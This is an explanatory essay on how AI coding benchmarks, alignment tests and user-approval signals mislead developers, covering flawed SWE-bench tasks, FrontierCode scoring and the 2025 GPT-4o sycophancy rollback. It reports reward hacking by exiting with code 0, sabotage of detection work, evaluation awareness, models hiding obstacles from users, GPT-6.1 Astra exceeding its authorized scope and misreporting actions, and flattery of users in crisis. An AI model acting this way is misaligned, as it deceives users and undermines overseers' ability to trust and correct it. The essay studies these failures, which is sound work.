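Tests can also reject good work. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that it had helped clean up in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

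That figure applies only to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark. If the rest are sound and those 82 are practically impossible, a model without inside knowledge can score at most about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

In 49 of the 82 faulty problems, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. For example, one task was to write a tool that reads type hints in Python code, but the hidden tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned. A model that solved the problem correctly but gave its function another name would fail. In another 26, the tests covered work that the description had left out.

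Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would be worth about six points on the benchmark. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. This is contamination, which means that a model's training data included test problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes, and Gemini could do so given only a task's identification number.

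OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken. Human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

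The best score on those tasks was 80.3%, but a model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score only about 70%. The best model must therefore have passed roughly a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that they accept an incomplete fix, but the reviewers found this fault in only 4.1% of all tasks by one count and 9.4% by the other, which isn't enough to explain all the extra passes. Models probably guessed or remembered some of the details that the prompts omitted. A developer who selected checkpoints by this score would partly be selecting for lucky guesses and memory.

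### Would maintainers merge the changes?

Passing even a sound test doesn't show whether a project would accept the work. In a METR study of this question, published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its attempts accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

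Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change didn't properly fix the problem or broke something else, even though it had passed every test. So maintainers' taste only partly explains the difference between the two scores.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might also have helped. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, but they agreed to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't cover models from late 2026.

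In the OpenHands study, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on most benchmarks but satisfied users less. METR's results help explain this, since it found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models it tested. The two studies didn't use the same Claude models, so the comparison is imprecise. Still, users may have been reacting to a real weakness that the benchmarks didn't measure. If so, the preference signal was the better guide.

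### How FrontierCode grades a change

FrontierCode, made by the coding company Cognition, tries to score what maintainers care about. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, they listed the criteria a good change must meet and marked some as blockers, the faults that would stop them from merging it. The score is

score = 0, if the change fails any blocker

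score = weighted share of criteria met, otherwise

The LOG_WARNING change scores zero because sending whole messages through the function is a blocker. Failing other criteria, such as readability, only lowers the score.

Ordinary tests check that the program works. A "reverse" test runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. If they pass, they couldn't have detected the bug. A scope check limits which files the agent may touch and how much it may change. A language model adapts the official tests to the names the agent chose, to avoid the get_annotation problem. A language model also judges qualities such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

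Version 2.0 came out on October 27, 2026, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts new emphasis on thoroughness, which covers requirements that an agent should be able to infer. If the user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighboring piece of code, the agent should fix both. The higher standard affected some models much more than others:

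| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The average score is the share of changes that clear every blocker multiplied by the average mark of those changes, so 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes. A model that cleared the blockers 60% of the time and then earned 82% of the available points would also score about 49%.

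The small differences at the top may be noise, as they often are on Arena. If version 2.0 has about as many tasks as the first version's 150, the margin of error on a single score could reach ±8 points. Comparing models on the same tasks reduces the noise, but a three-point lead could still be due to chance. The drop of more than 20 points for Muse Wonder, which ranks fourth in Arena's text votes, is much harder to explain that way.

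The get_annotation and LOG_WARNING cases also raise a question of fairness, because in both, working code fails over something the instructions didn't spell out. The maintainer can give a practical reason for wanting the whole warning to go through one function, but a function's exact name usually matters only for passing the test. An unstated requirement should be one that a competent newcomer could work out from the code and the purpose of the task.

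Even then, "mergeable" isn't a fixed standard. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their projects had once accepted, and in 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from what the project merged. The benchmark therefore applies a stricter standard than real projects sometimes do. It also reintroduces taste, but through an expert's written criteria rather than a quick vote.

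### What reward hacking does to wider behavior

A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that cheating on coding tests can affect how a model behaves elsewhere.

The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real production training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable. One trick was to end the program early with exit code 0, which signals success, so the test system recorded a pass even though the tests hadn't finished.

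The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also started to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious requests and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers had it work on code for the study itself, it tried in 12% of cases to sabotage work that would have helped them detect reward hacking.

Anthropic then applied ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well on chat-style tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. This is a serious problem for a developer who combines the two signals. A faulty task reward can teach bad conduct, and preference training can then remove it from the conversations people vote on but not from the work they don't watch.

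One remedy was to change the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. Apparently the harm came less from the cheating itself than from learning to do something the model had reason to think was forbidden. More varied safety training also worked, as did preventing the cheating.

The study shows that real training tasks can have this effect. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers supplied the tricks and selected the vulnerable tasks. More recently, agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation broke the rules, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

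Designers can look for shortcuts before training begins. For each FrontierCode task, the author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with deliberately bad work, and Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for more tricks. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the official one to check that the criteria accept it. This process is expensive and finds only the tricks that the author or Devin comes up with, while a model in training may try thousands of approaches.

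### What task scores leave out

#### Telling the user what went wrong

An agent often can't finish a job as requested. Suppose a shop owner asks for total sales across three branches, but one branch's file is missing. The agent could give the total for two branches and explain what is missing, or it could estimate the third branch's sales from last year's figures and present the total without mentioning the estimate. A test that accepts totals within a certain range would fail the first response, but it would pass the second if the estimated total happened to fall within that range.

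OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a similar fault in current models. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

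Rewarding finished work could produce this habit, because it gives no credit for honestly reporting unfinished work. But preference training could produce it too, since users may prefer a reply that sounds complete. The models improve when given added instructions, which shows that they can report obstacles but don't do so reliably by default.

#### Asking what the user meant

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a clarifying question. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing what the user wants, guessing averages 0.2 points and asking scores zero, so a model trained on this score should always guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model should ask instead. With that penalty, guessing scores better than asking only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

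Coding benchmarks often leave out the conversation that would have clarified what a solution should include. One SWE-bench Verified problem came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three. A human contributor could have asked the maintainers what else they wanted. OpenAI points out that people wrote these problem reports for human collaborators, who often discussed them at length before agreeing on a solution.

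FrontierCode 2.0 puts more emphasis on the agent working alone. Cognition describes the ideal agent as one that infers the user's wishes from an informal request and doesn't need repeated clarifications. That suits a developer who wants to hand over a routine repair, but it would be a bad rule for the letter to the bank, where a question would take the owner a few seconds to answer and a wrong assumption could lose them the loan. Whether a model should ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which a pass mark usually doesn't reflect.

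#### Clarity and open-ended advice

A correct answer can be hard to follow, and a test that scores only the final number doesn't measure that. Anthropic bases its claim that Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models on what testers found. Their findings are a form of preference signal, which is sensible for judging clarity because asking readers is a better way to find out whether they understood something than checking the answer against a key.

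Advice is even harder to score. If the owner asks whether to take out the loan, there is no number to check against an answer key. A test can check the interest calculation, but not whether the model weighed the risks sensibly or noticed that the owner sounded desperate. Even a rubric would depend on someone's opinion of what good advice is.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real office tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that also runs benchmarks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead its own Capabilities Index. The result is a reason not to treat a record score as evidence that a model can take over a job, though one employer's tasks don't represent all work, and the index was never meant to predict whether Epoch would accept a particular piece of work.

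### Alignment tests are benchmarks too

A developer might try to fill these gaps by testing a model's conduct, for example whether it deceives its user or oversteps its instructions. But training can raise the score on such a test without improving the conduct the test is meant to measure.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) demonstrated this with older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases resembling an alignment test improved its score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits. The model had learned to handle a familiar kind of test case, which is overfitting in Lambert's sense, with good behavior in place of mathematics.

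Training generalized better when the material was less like the test. In one experiment, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

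A developer could not have told from the original test score alone which training generalized and which didn't; that took the separate audits. An alignment test is therefore most informative when the developer keeps it, and cases much like it, out of both training and checkpoint selection. Once the team has tuned a model against the test for several months, a high score could mean that the training generalized or only that the model does well on cases like those in the test.

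Models may also recognize when they are being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when OpenAI was evaluating it. If a model knows it is being tested, its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it acts when it believes the work is real. This is much less of a concern for mathematics scores, because a model can't fake solving a problem it can't solve.

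### The case for objective checks

Despite these faults, a check made by a rule or a program has one clear advantage over a vote: tone can't affect the result. Benchmarks that use a language model as judge lose much of this protection, since the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the sycophantic answer far more often than people did.

People can also inspect a check. OpenAI's engineers could read each faulty test and say what was wrong with it. A developer can then repair the test and rescore old answers without recruiting anyone. Developers can't repair a vote this way, and Prolific couldn't explain about a third of the choices in its own study. Audits also take less human work now, because AI agents can run the tests and examine failed attempts before a person makes the final decision.

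Public tasks let outsiders find faults but can leak into training data. Cognition doesn't plan to publish the FrontierCode tasks, which protects them from contamination but leaves outsiders dependent on the company's own quality checks. Epoch AI labels the public benchmark *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info". Cognition also sells a coding agent and trains models, so independence matters, though when the standard rose, its own SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition listed.

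The gains in competence are also real, even if the scores exaggerate them. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in only eight months, and faulty tasks and memorization can't account for most of that rise. METR's maintainers provide some outside confirmation. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many of the failures shifted from code that didn't pass the tests to code that passed but was poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

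Objective checks work best when passing them is almost the same as achieving the goal. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a language that a program can verify step by step. The program rejects a proof with a missing step, however confident or charming the explanation around it. People still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

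## What went wrong when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on user feedback?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered people. This is the best-documented case of training on user approval going wrong in a commercial product. Before the release, the new version had done well on the company's benchmarks and the users who tried it had liked it, so the two signals agreed. The only warning came from staff who had spent time talking to the model.

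Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's account and from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### How the update reached users

OpenAI's teams usually test small changes to training separately, then combine them in one model. The April update included fresher data and changes to how the model used feedback and memory. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. When they A/B tested these, a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

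HH then went to the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had opened a discussion channel about HH's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

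In the newspaper's account, staff had identified the fault before the launch and managers overruled them, while in OpenAI's, managers had only a general unease to go on. In both accounts, nobody had a score for sycophancy, because OpenAI had no release test for it. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, did discourage sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

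OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried it. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds the decision understandable. Researchers learn to trust what they can measure, and a company may look at hundreds of scores before a release. When so many scores agree, it's easy to assume they cover everything important.

The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd praise. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth. Users chose which examples to share, so these reports don't show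 how often the model behaved this way.

On Sunday night, April 27, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it started restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

The A/B test could have been accurate despite the public complaints. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even if 99% of them liked the update, five million people could still have objected to it, with little effect on the average. The complaints were also more informative than the ratings, because people explained what they disliked and posted the conversations. This user feedback helped OpenAI find the problem, but no one had turned feedback of this kind into a reward.

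### How an extra reward can reverse a model's behavior

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI hasn't published the rewards or their weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen.

Suppose a model can correct the shop owner's 20% or agree with it. The primary reward scores the honest answer 0.2 higher, and the user-feedback reward scores the agreeable answer 0.5 higher. If developers add the feedback reward with weight w, the honest answer's lead in total reward is

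0.2 − 0.5w

The honest answer's lead in total reward falls to zero when the weight on feedback, w, reaches 0.4. Above that weight, the agreeable answer has the higher total reward, although the primary reward hasn't changed and is still higher for the honest answer.

The earlier formula for a fully trained model, in which β limits how far training can move it, becomes

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(−(0.2 − 0.5w)/β)

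The table shows the result for a model that initially agrees 20% of the time, with a β of 0.1.

| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer's lead | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 40% |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 65% |
| 1.0 | −0.3 | 83% |

The feedback reward has an effect even below the tipping point. With a weight of 0.2, the model agrees more than twice as often as it would without it, though less often than before training. A smaller β makes the change much more abrupt. With a β of 0.02, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 increases agreement from 2% to 75%.

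The honest answer loses its lead at a smaller weight on the new reward if adding that reward reduces the old one's weight. If the two weights must add up to 1, the honest answer's lead is 0.2(1 − w) − 0.5w, which reaches zero when w is about 0.29. OpenAI's phrase "weakened the influence" is consistent with the old reward's weight being reduced or staying the same.

OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial individually. The same example shows how testing changes separately could miss a problem that appears when they are combined. Suppose one team adds user feedback with a weight of 0.3, which leaves the honest answer 0.05 ahead. Another team makes a different change that cuts the honest answer's lead in the primary reward from 0.2 to 0.12. The honest answer still wins under either change alone, but with both, its lead becomes 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03 and the agreeable answer wins.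 A test would detect this only if it measured sycophancy in the combined model.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, but a thumbs rating applies to a single answer, so this one would have to be trained differently. A standard way is to minimize −log σ(r) for an answer with a thumbs-up and −log(1 − σ(r)) for one with a thumbs-down.

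A rating of a single reply can reflect the user's mood as well as the reply's quality, a source of error that paired comparisons largely avoid. A business owner who has just had a strong year may click thumbs-up whatever the reply says. Replies to good news also tend to contain congratulations, so the reward model could learn to reward congratulations even though the good news caused the approval. In a paired comparison, both replies respond to the same news, so the owner's mood favors neither.

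Lambert wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down in frustration, often for a good reason, as OpenAI also points out, but it is less clear why they click thumbs-up. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer, and ChatGPT's users were rating the answers to their own requests for advice.

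Users also often rate a reply before they can see its results. The shop owner rates the reply while the letter to the bank is still a draft. If the bank rejects the letter a month later, the owner is unlikely to go back and change the rating. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

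A model can learn to praise people much faster than it can learn to give better business advice, so most of the available gain in reward early in training may come from praise. Lambert goes further, claiming that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. That is too strong, because the weights on the rewards also matter.

It is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined HH and found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its published account, where it called its explanation an early assessment and said that the changes "may have played a part". It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Georgetown Law also cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer,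 who said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

These explanations are compatible, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each factor contributed. OpenAI could find out by retraining the same model without the thumbs reward and measuring the difference, but it hasn't published such a result. The case is therefore good evidence that a release process built around user approval and benchmarks can miss serious sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy.

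### Why A/B testing selects for retention

The A/B test could have pushed the model towards flattery even without the thumbs reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Choosing releases by that rate favors every trait that brings people back.

A rough calculation shows how this could add up. Suppose five candidate versions are equally capable but differ in how flattering they are and in other traits that affect whether users return. If their return rates follow a normal distribution, the best of the five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If flattery and return rate have a correlation of 0.5 across the candidates, the winner will on average be

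0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58

standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. That is a small change, but the next round starts from the winner. After five rounds with as much new variation each time, the model would be about 2.9 standard deviations more flattering than the original candidates. In early May 2025, OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch.

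These numbers are invented, and the process can stop at any round if someone checks for flattery. Selection is also weaker than reinforcement learning, but engineers who see warmer versions keep winning A/B tests have a reason to build more of them, so the next candidates won't vary at random.

The April test was also a poor check on the thumbs reward. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up, and a model trained to earn them should do well on such a test, so a good result would partly confirm that the training had worked as designed. To check whether rewarding thumbs-up was a good idea, OpenAI needed a measure that the training hadn't targeted, such as how often the model corrected a user's false claim.

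Lambert rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and calls the episode a training and evaluation error. People who lead behavior training at AI companies told Lambert about more pressing problems, and retention wasn't "remotely on their radar". That may well be true of the people who design the rewards, but if other people choose which version to release partly by how often users return, the model can still drift towards retaining users without anyone intending it.

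Returning users are some evidence of quality. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. A chatbot that kept getting sums wrong would presumably lose users. But the company's own research with MIT suggests that heavy use isn't a reliable sign of benefit. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

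### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI said the rollback returned users to a version with "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, which would include GG.

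OpenAI could have rolled back further than GG, but it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. So task performance also helped keep a flattering model in use. A developer who chose models only by their mathematics and coding scores would have had no reason to reject GG. Neither account says whether GG's training included a thumbs reward, so its sycophancy may have had a different source.

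GG was the default model again until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. There is also no comparison group, and some of these people might have had a crisis without a chatbot. The cases are a reason to take excessive validation seriously, but they don't establish how many crises it caused.

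### What OpenAI promised and what it did

Before April 2025, OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception mainly to track overall progress. After the rollback, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped HH.

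The company also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on the tests had already begun and that the episode made it more urgent. Soon after the rollback, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that experts saw no easy fix. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification.

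GPT-5, the next default model, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found that it was better at detecting mental-health problems, although it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. This is some outside evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show which of OpenAI's changes was responsible, because GPT-5 was a new model and may have differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

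OpenAI's first statement said it would revise how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The company never promised to stop training on user feedback. The revision addresses the timing problem, since a shop owner who loses a loan over a wrong figure will eventually be less satisfied, but it doesn't help an owner who never discovers the mistake. HH had also won on daily return, which covers a longer period than a click on one answer, so a longer time horizon may not be enough to make approval a safe target.

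OpenAI also promised to give users more control over the model's personality. By late 2025, users could choose between settings such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The default personality therefore matters less, but people who want flattery can still choose it.

### Pressure to use more feedback

Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Fortune (2026) describes similar complaints about GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

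In December Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of leaderboards like Arena.

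Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI was willing to accept more sycophancy in return for engagement. The quoted words don't establish that. Better use of user signals could mean giving approval more weight, but it could also mean filtering out ratings that reward flattery or learning more from complaints. Outsiders can't tell which it was without the weights or the results of sycophancy tests from before and after the memo.

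The memo does show how strong the pressure was to keep using user feedback. Seven months after OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for a failed update, its chief executive was asking for more work on user signals and a higher place in a public-vote ranking. Llama 4 Maverick had already shown that a developer can climb many places in that ranking with a version tuned for conversation. A company that makes the ranking a goal gives its teams a reason to tune models this way, even if thumbs ratings are not part of any model's reward.

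### A release stopped by alignment tests

By 2026 OpenAI had a stricter check than the one it promised in 2025, which applied to launches. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning a model must pass before the company's own staff start using it.

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorized, and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken. The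 model was meant to power both ChatGPT and Codex.

The decision suggests that OpenAI kept at least part of its promise, because a problem with the model's behavior stopped a planned launch. But it was in one way easier than the 2025 decision about HH, when managers had to weigh good scores against the impressions of a few testers, because the warning in 2026 was itself a test result. The cancellation therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if experienced testers disliked a model that had passed every test and won its A/B comparison.

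GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were also different. It overstepped its instructions and misreported its work, which are problems of agentic tasks, and the reports don't mention flattery or user ratings. OpenAI's decision is evidence that it now acts on some alignment tests, but it doesn't show how much weight user approval has in training. A model can also pass the process and still have such faults. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, still sometimes left obstacles out of its reports.

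Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for canceling GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection also applies to HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released. In both cases, OpenAI built the model, chose the tests and set the standard for release. It could change these rules on its own, and it was under pressure to gain users.

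## What do experiments show when models are trained on user approval?

The GPT-4o update doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings, but researchers have trained models on approval in more controlled settings and measured other outcomes too. They need these other measures because approval can rise for different reasons. Answers may improve in ways that benchmarks miss, say much the same thing in a more appealing style, or get worse in ways that users don't notice.

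### Ten agents and one base model

In the most recent of these experiments, RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents post-train the same Nvidia base model in September and October 2026. The agents' own models came from ten companies and included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Each agent chose its own data and training methods, and had up to six days and 1,000 hours of GPU time.

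The researchers ran the ten finished assistants on 20 benchmarks. To put different tests on one scale, they used NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant that Nvidia itself had made from the same base model:

progress = 100 × (assistant's score − base model's score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base model's score)

An assistant's overall progress is its median progress across the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct clearly beat the base model. People at a conference and online also compared the assistants' answers blind, and the ratings are based on 795 of their votes.

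Benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.73. With ten models, anything beyond about ±0.65 is unlikely to be chance, so the two measures did agree to some extent. But individual benchmarks differed a great deal:

| Benchmark | What it tests | ρ with human rating |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, marked by a language model | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult open-ended prompts, marked by a language model | 0.85 |
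| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

WildBench probably benefits from sharing a source with the arena. Its prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, as did most of the ready-made questions that arena visitors could pick.

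AIME hardly separated nine of the ten assistants, which each solved 20% or fewer of its 30 problems, so its low figure doesn't show that voters are indifferent to mathematics. The tenth, trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, solved 66.7% but came eighth in the human ratings. It had learned to reason at great length, which helped it on AIME but made it a worse assistant for ordinary questions. In 8.6% of its arena answers, the reasoning used up the available space and the platform had to prompt it for a final answer.

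Voters also tended to choose the longer answer, which won 72% of decisive votes overall and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

### Training again with the votes

In the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own assistant, including the questions, both answers and the votes. It then had three more days and about 500 GPU-hours to improve the assistant. Nine of the ten agents used the comparisons for training. Four paired the answer people preferred with a worse one, four used preferred answers as examples to imitate, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own corrected answers. The agent running on MiniMax M3.1 Flash didn't train on its comparisons.

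A second arena compared the ten new assistants and included NVIDIA Instruct, the only model that was in both arenas. Eight of the ten had narrowed their style-controlled gap to NVIDIA Instruct, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Their median benchmark progress rose by only 2 points, and the changes in the two measures were unrelated (ρ = −0.19).

Huang and colleagues conclude that feedback helped most agents, but the ratings support this only weakly. NVIDIA Instruct, the reference model, didn't change between the two stages, yet its rating fell from 1,094 to 1,054. Because ratings in each arena are set to average 1,000, this fall accounts for the agents' entire average gain. The fall could easily be chance, since the margin of error was about ±105 on the first rating and ±49 on the second, or about ±116 on the difference. Eight agents narrowed their gap with the reference,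 but all eight gaps depend on the reference's rating, so they can't be counted as separate successes.

Comparing each assistant with the average of its own arena avoids this problem. By that measure, the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose 132 points, with a margin of error of about ±82. The changes for the other nine were all within their margins of error.

The lack of a relationship between the two changes is therefore also weak evidence. If most of the changes are small and noisy, they will look unrelated even if voters prefer models with better benchmark performance. The correlation between progress and the ratings themselves also fell, from 0.72 with style control in the first stage to 0.30 in the second. Part of that fall is expected because the models became more alike, with the ten assistants' ratings spanning 208 points in the first stage and 132 in the second.

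The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the votes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Every agent had extra time and computing power as well as feedback, and most mixed the comparisons with much larger amounts of other data. Giving half of the agents the extra days but no votes would have come closer to isolating that effect.

### A better assistant, a shorter one and a less safe one

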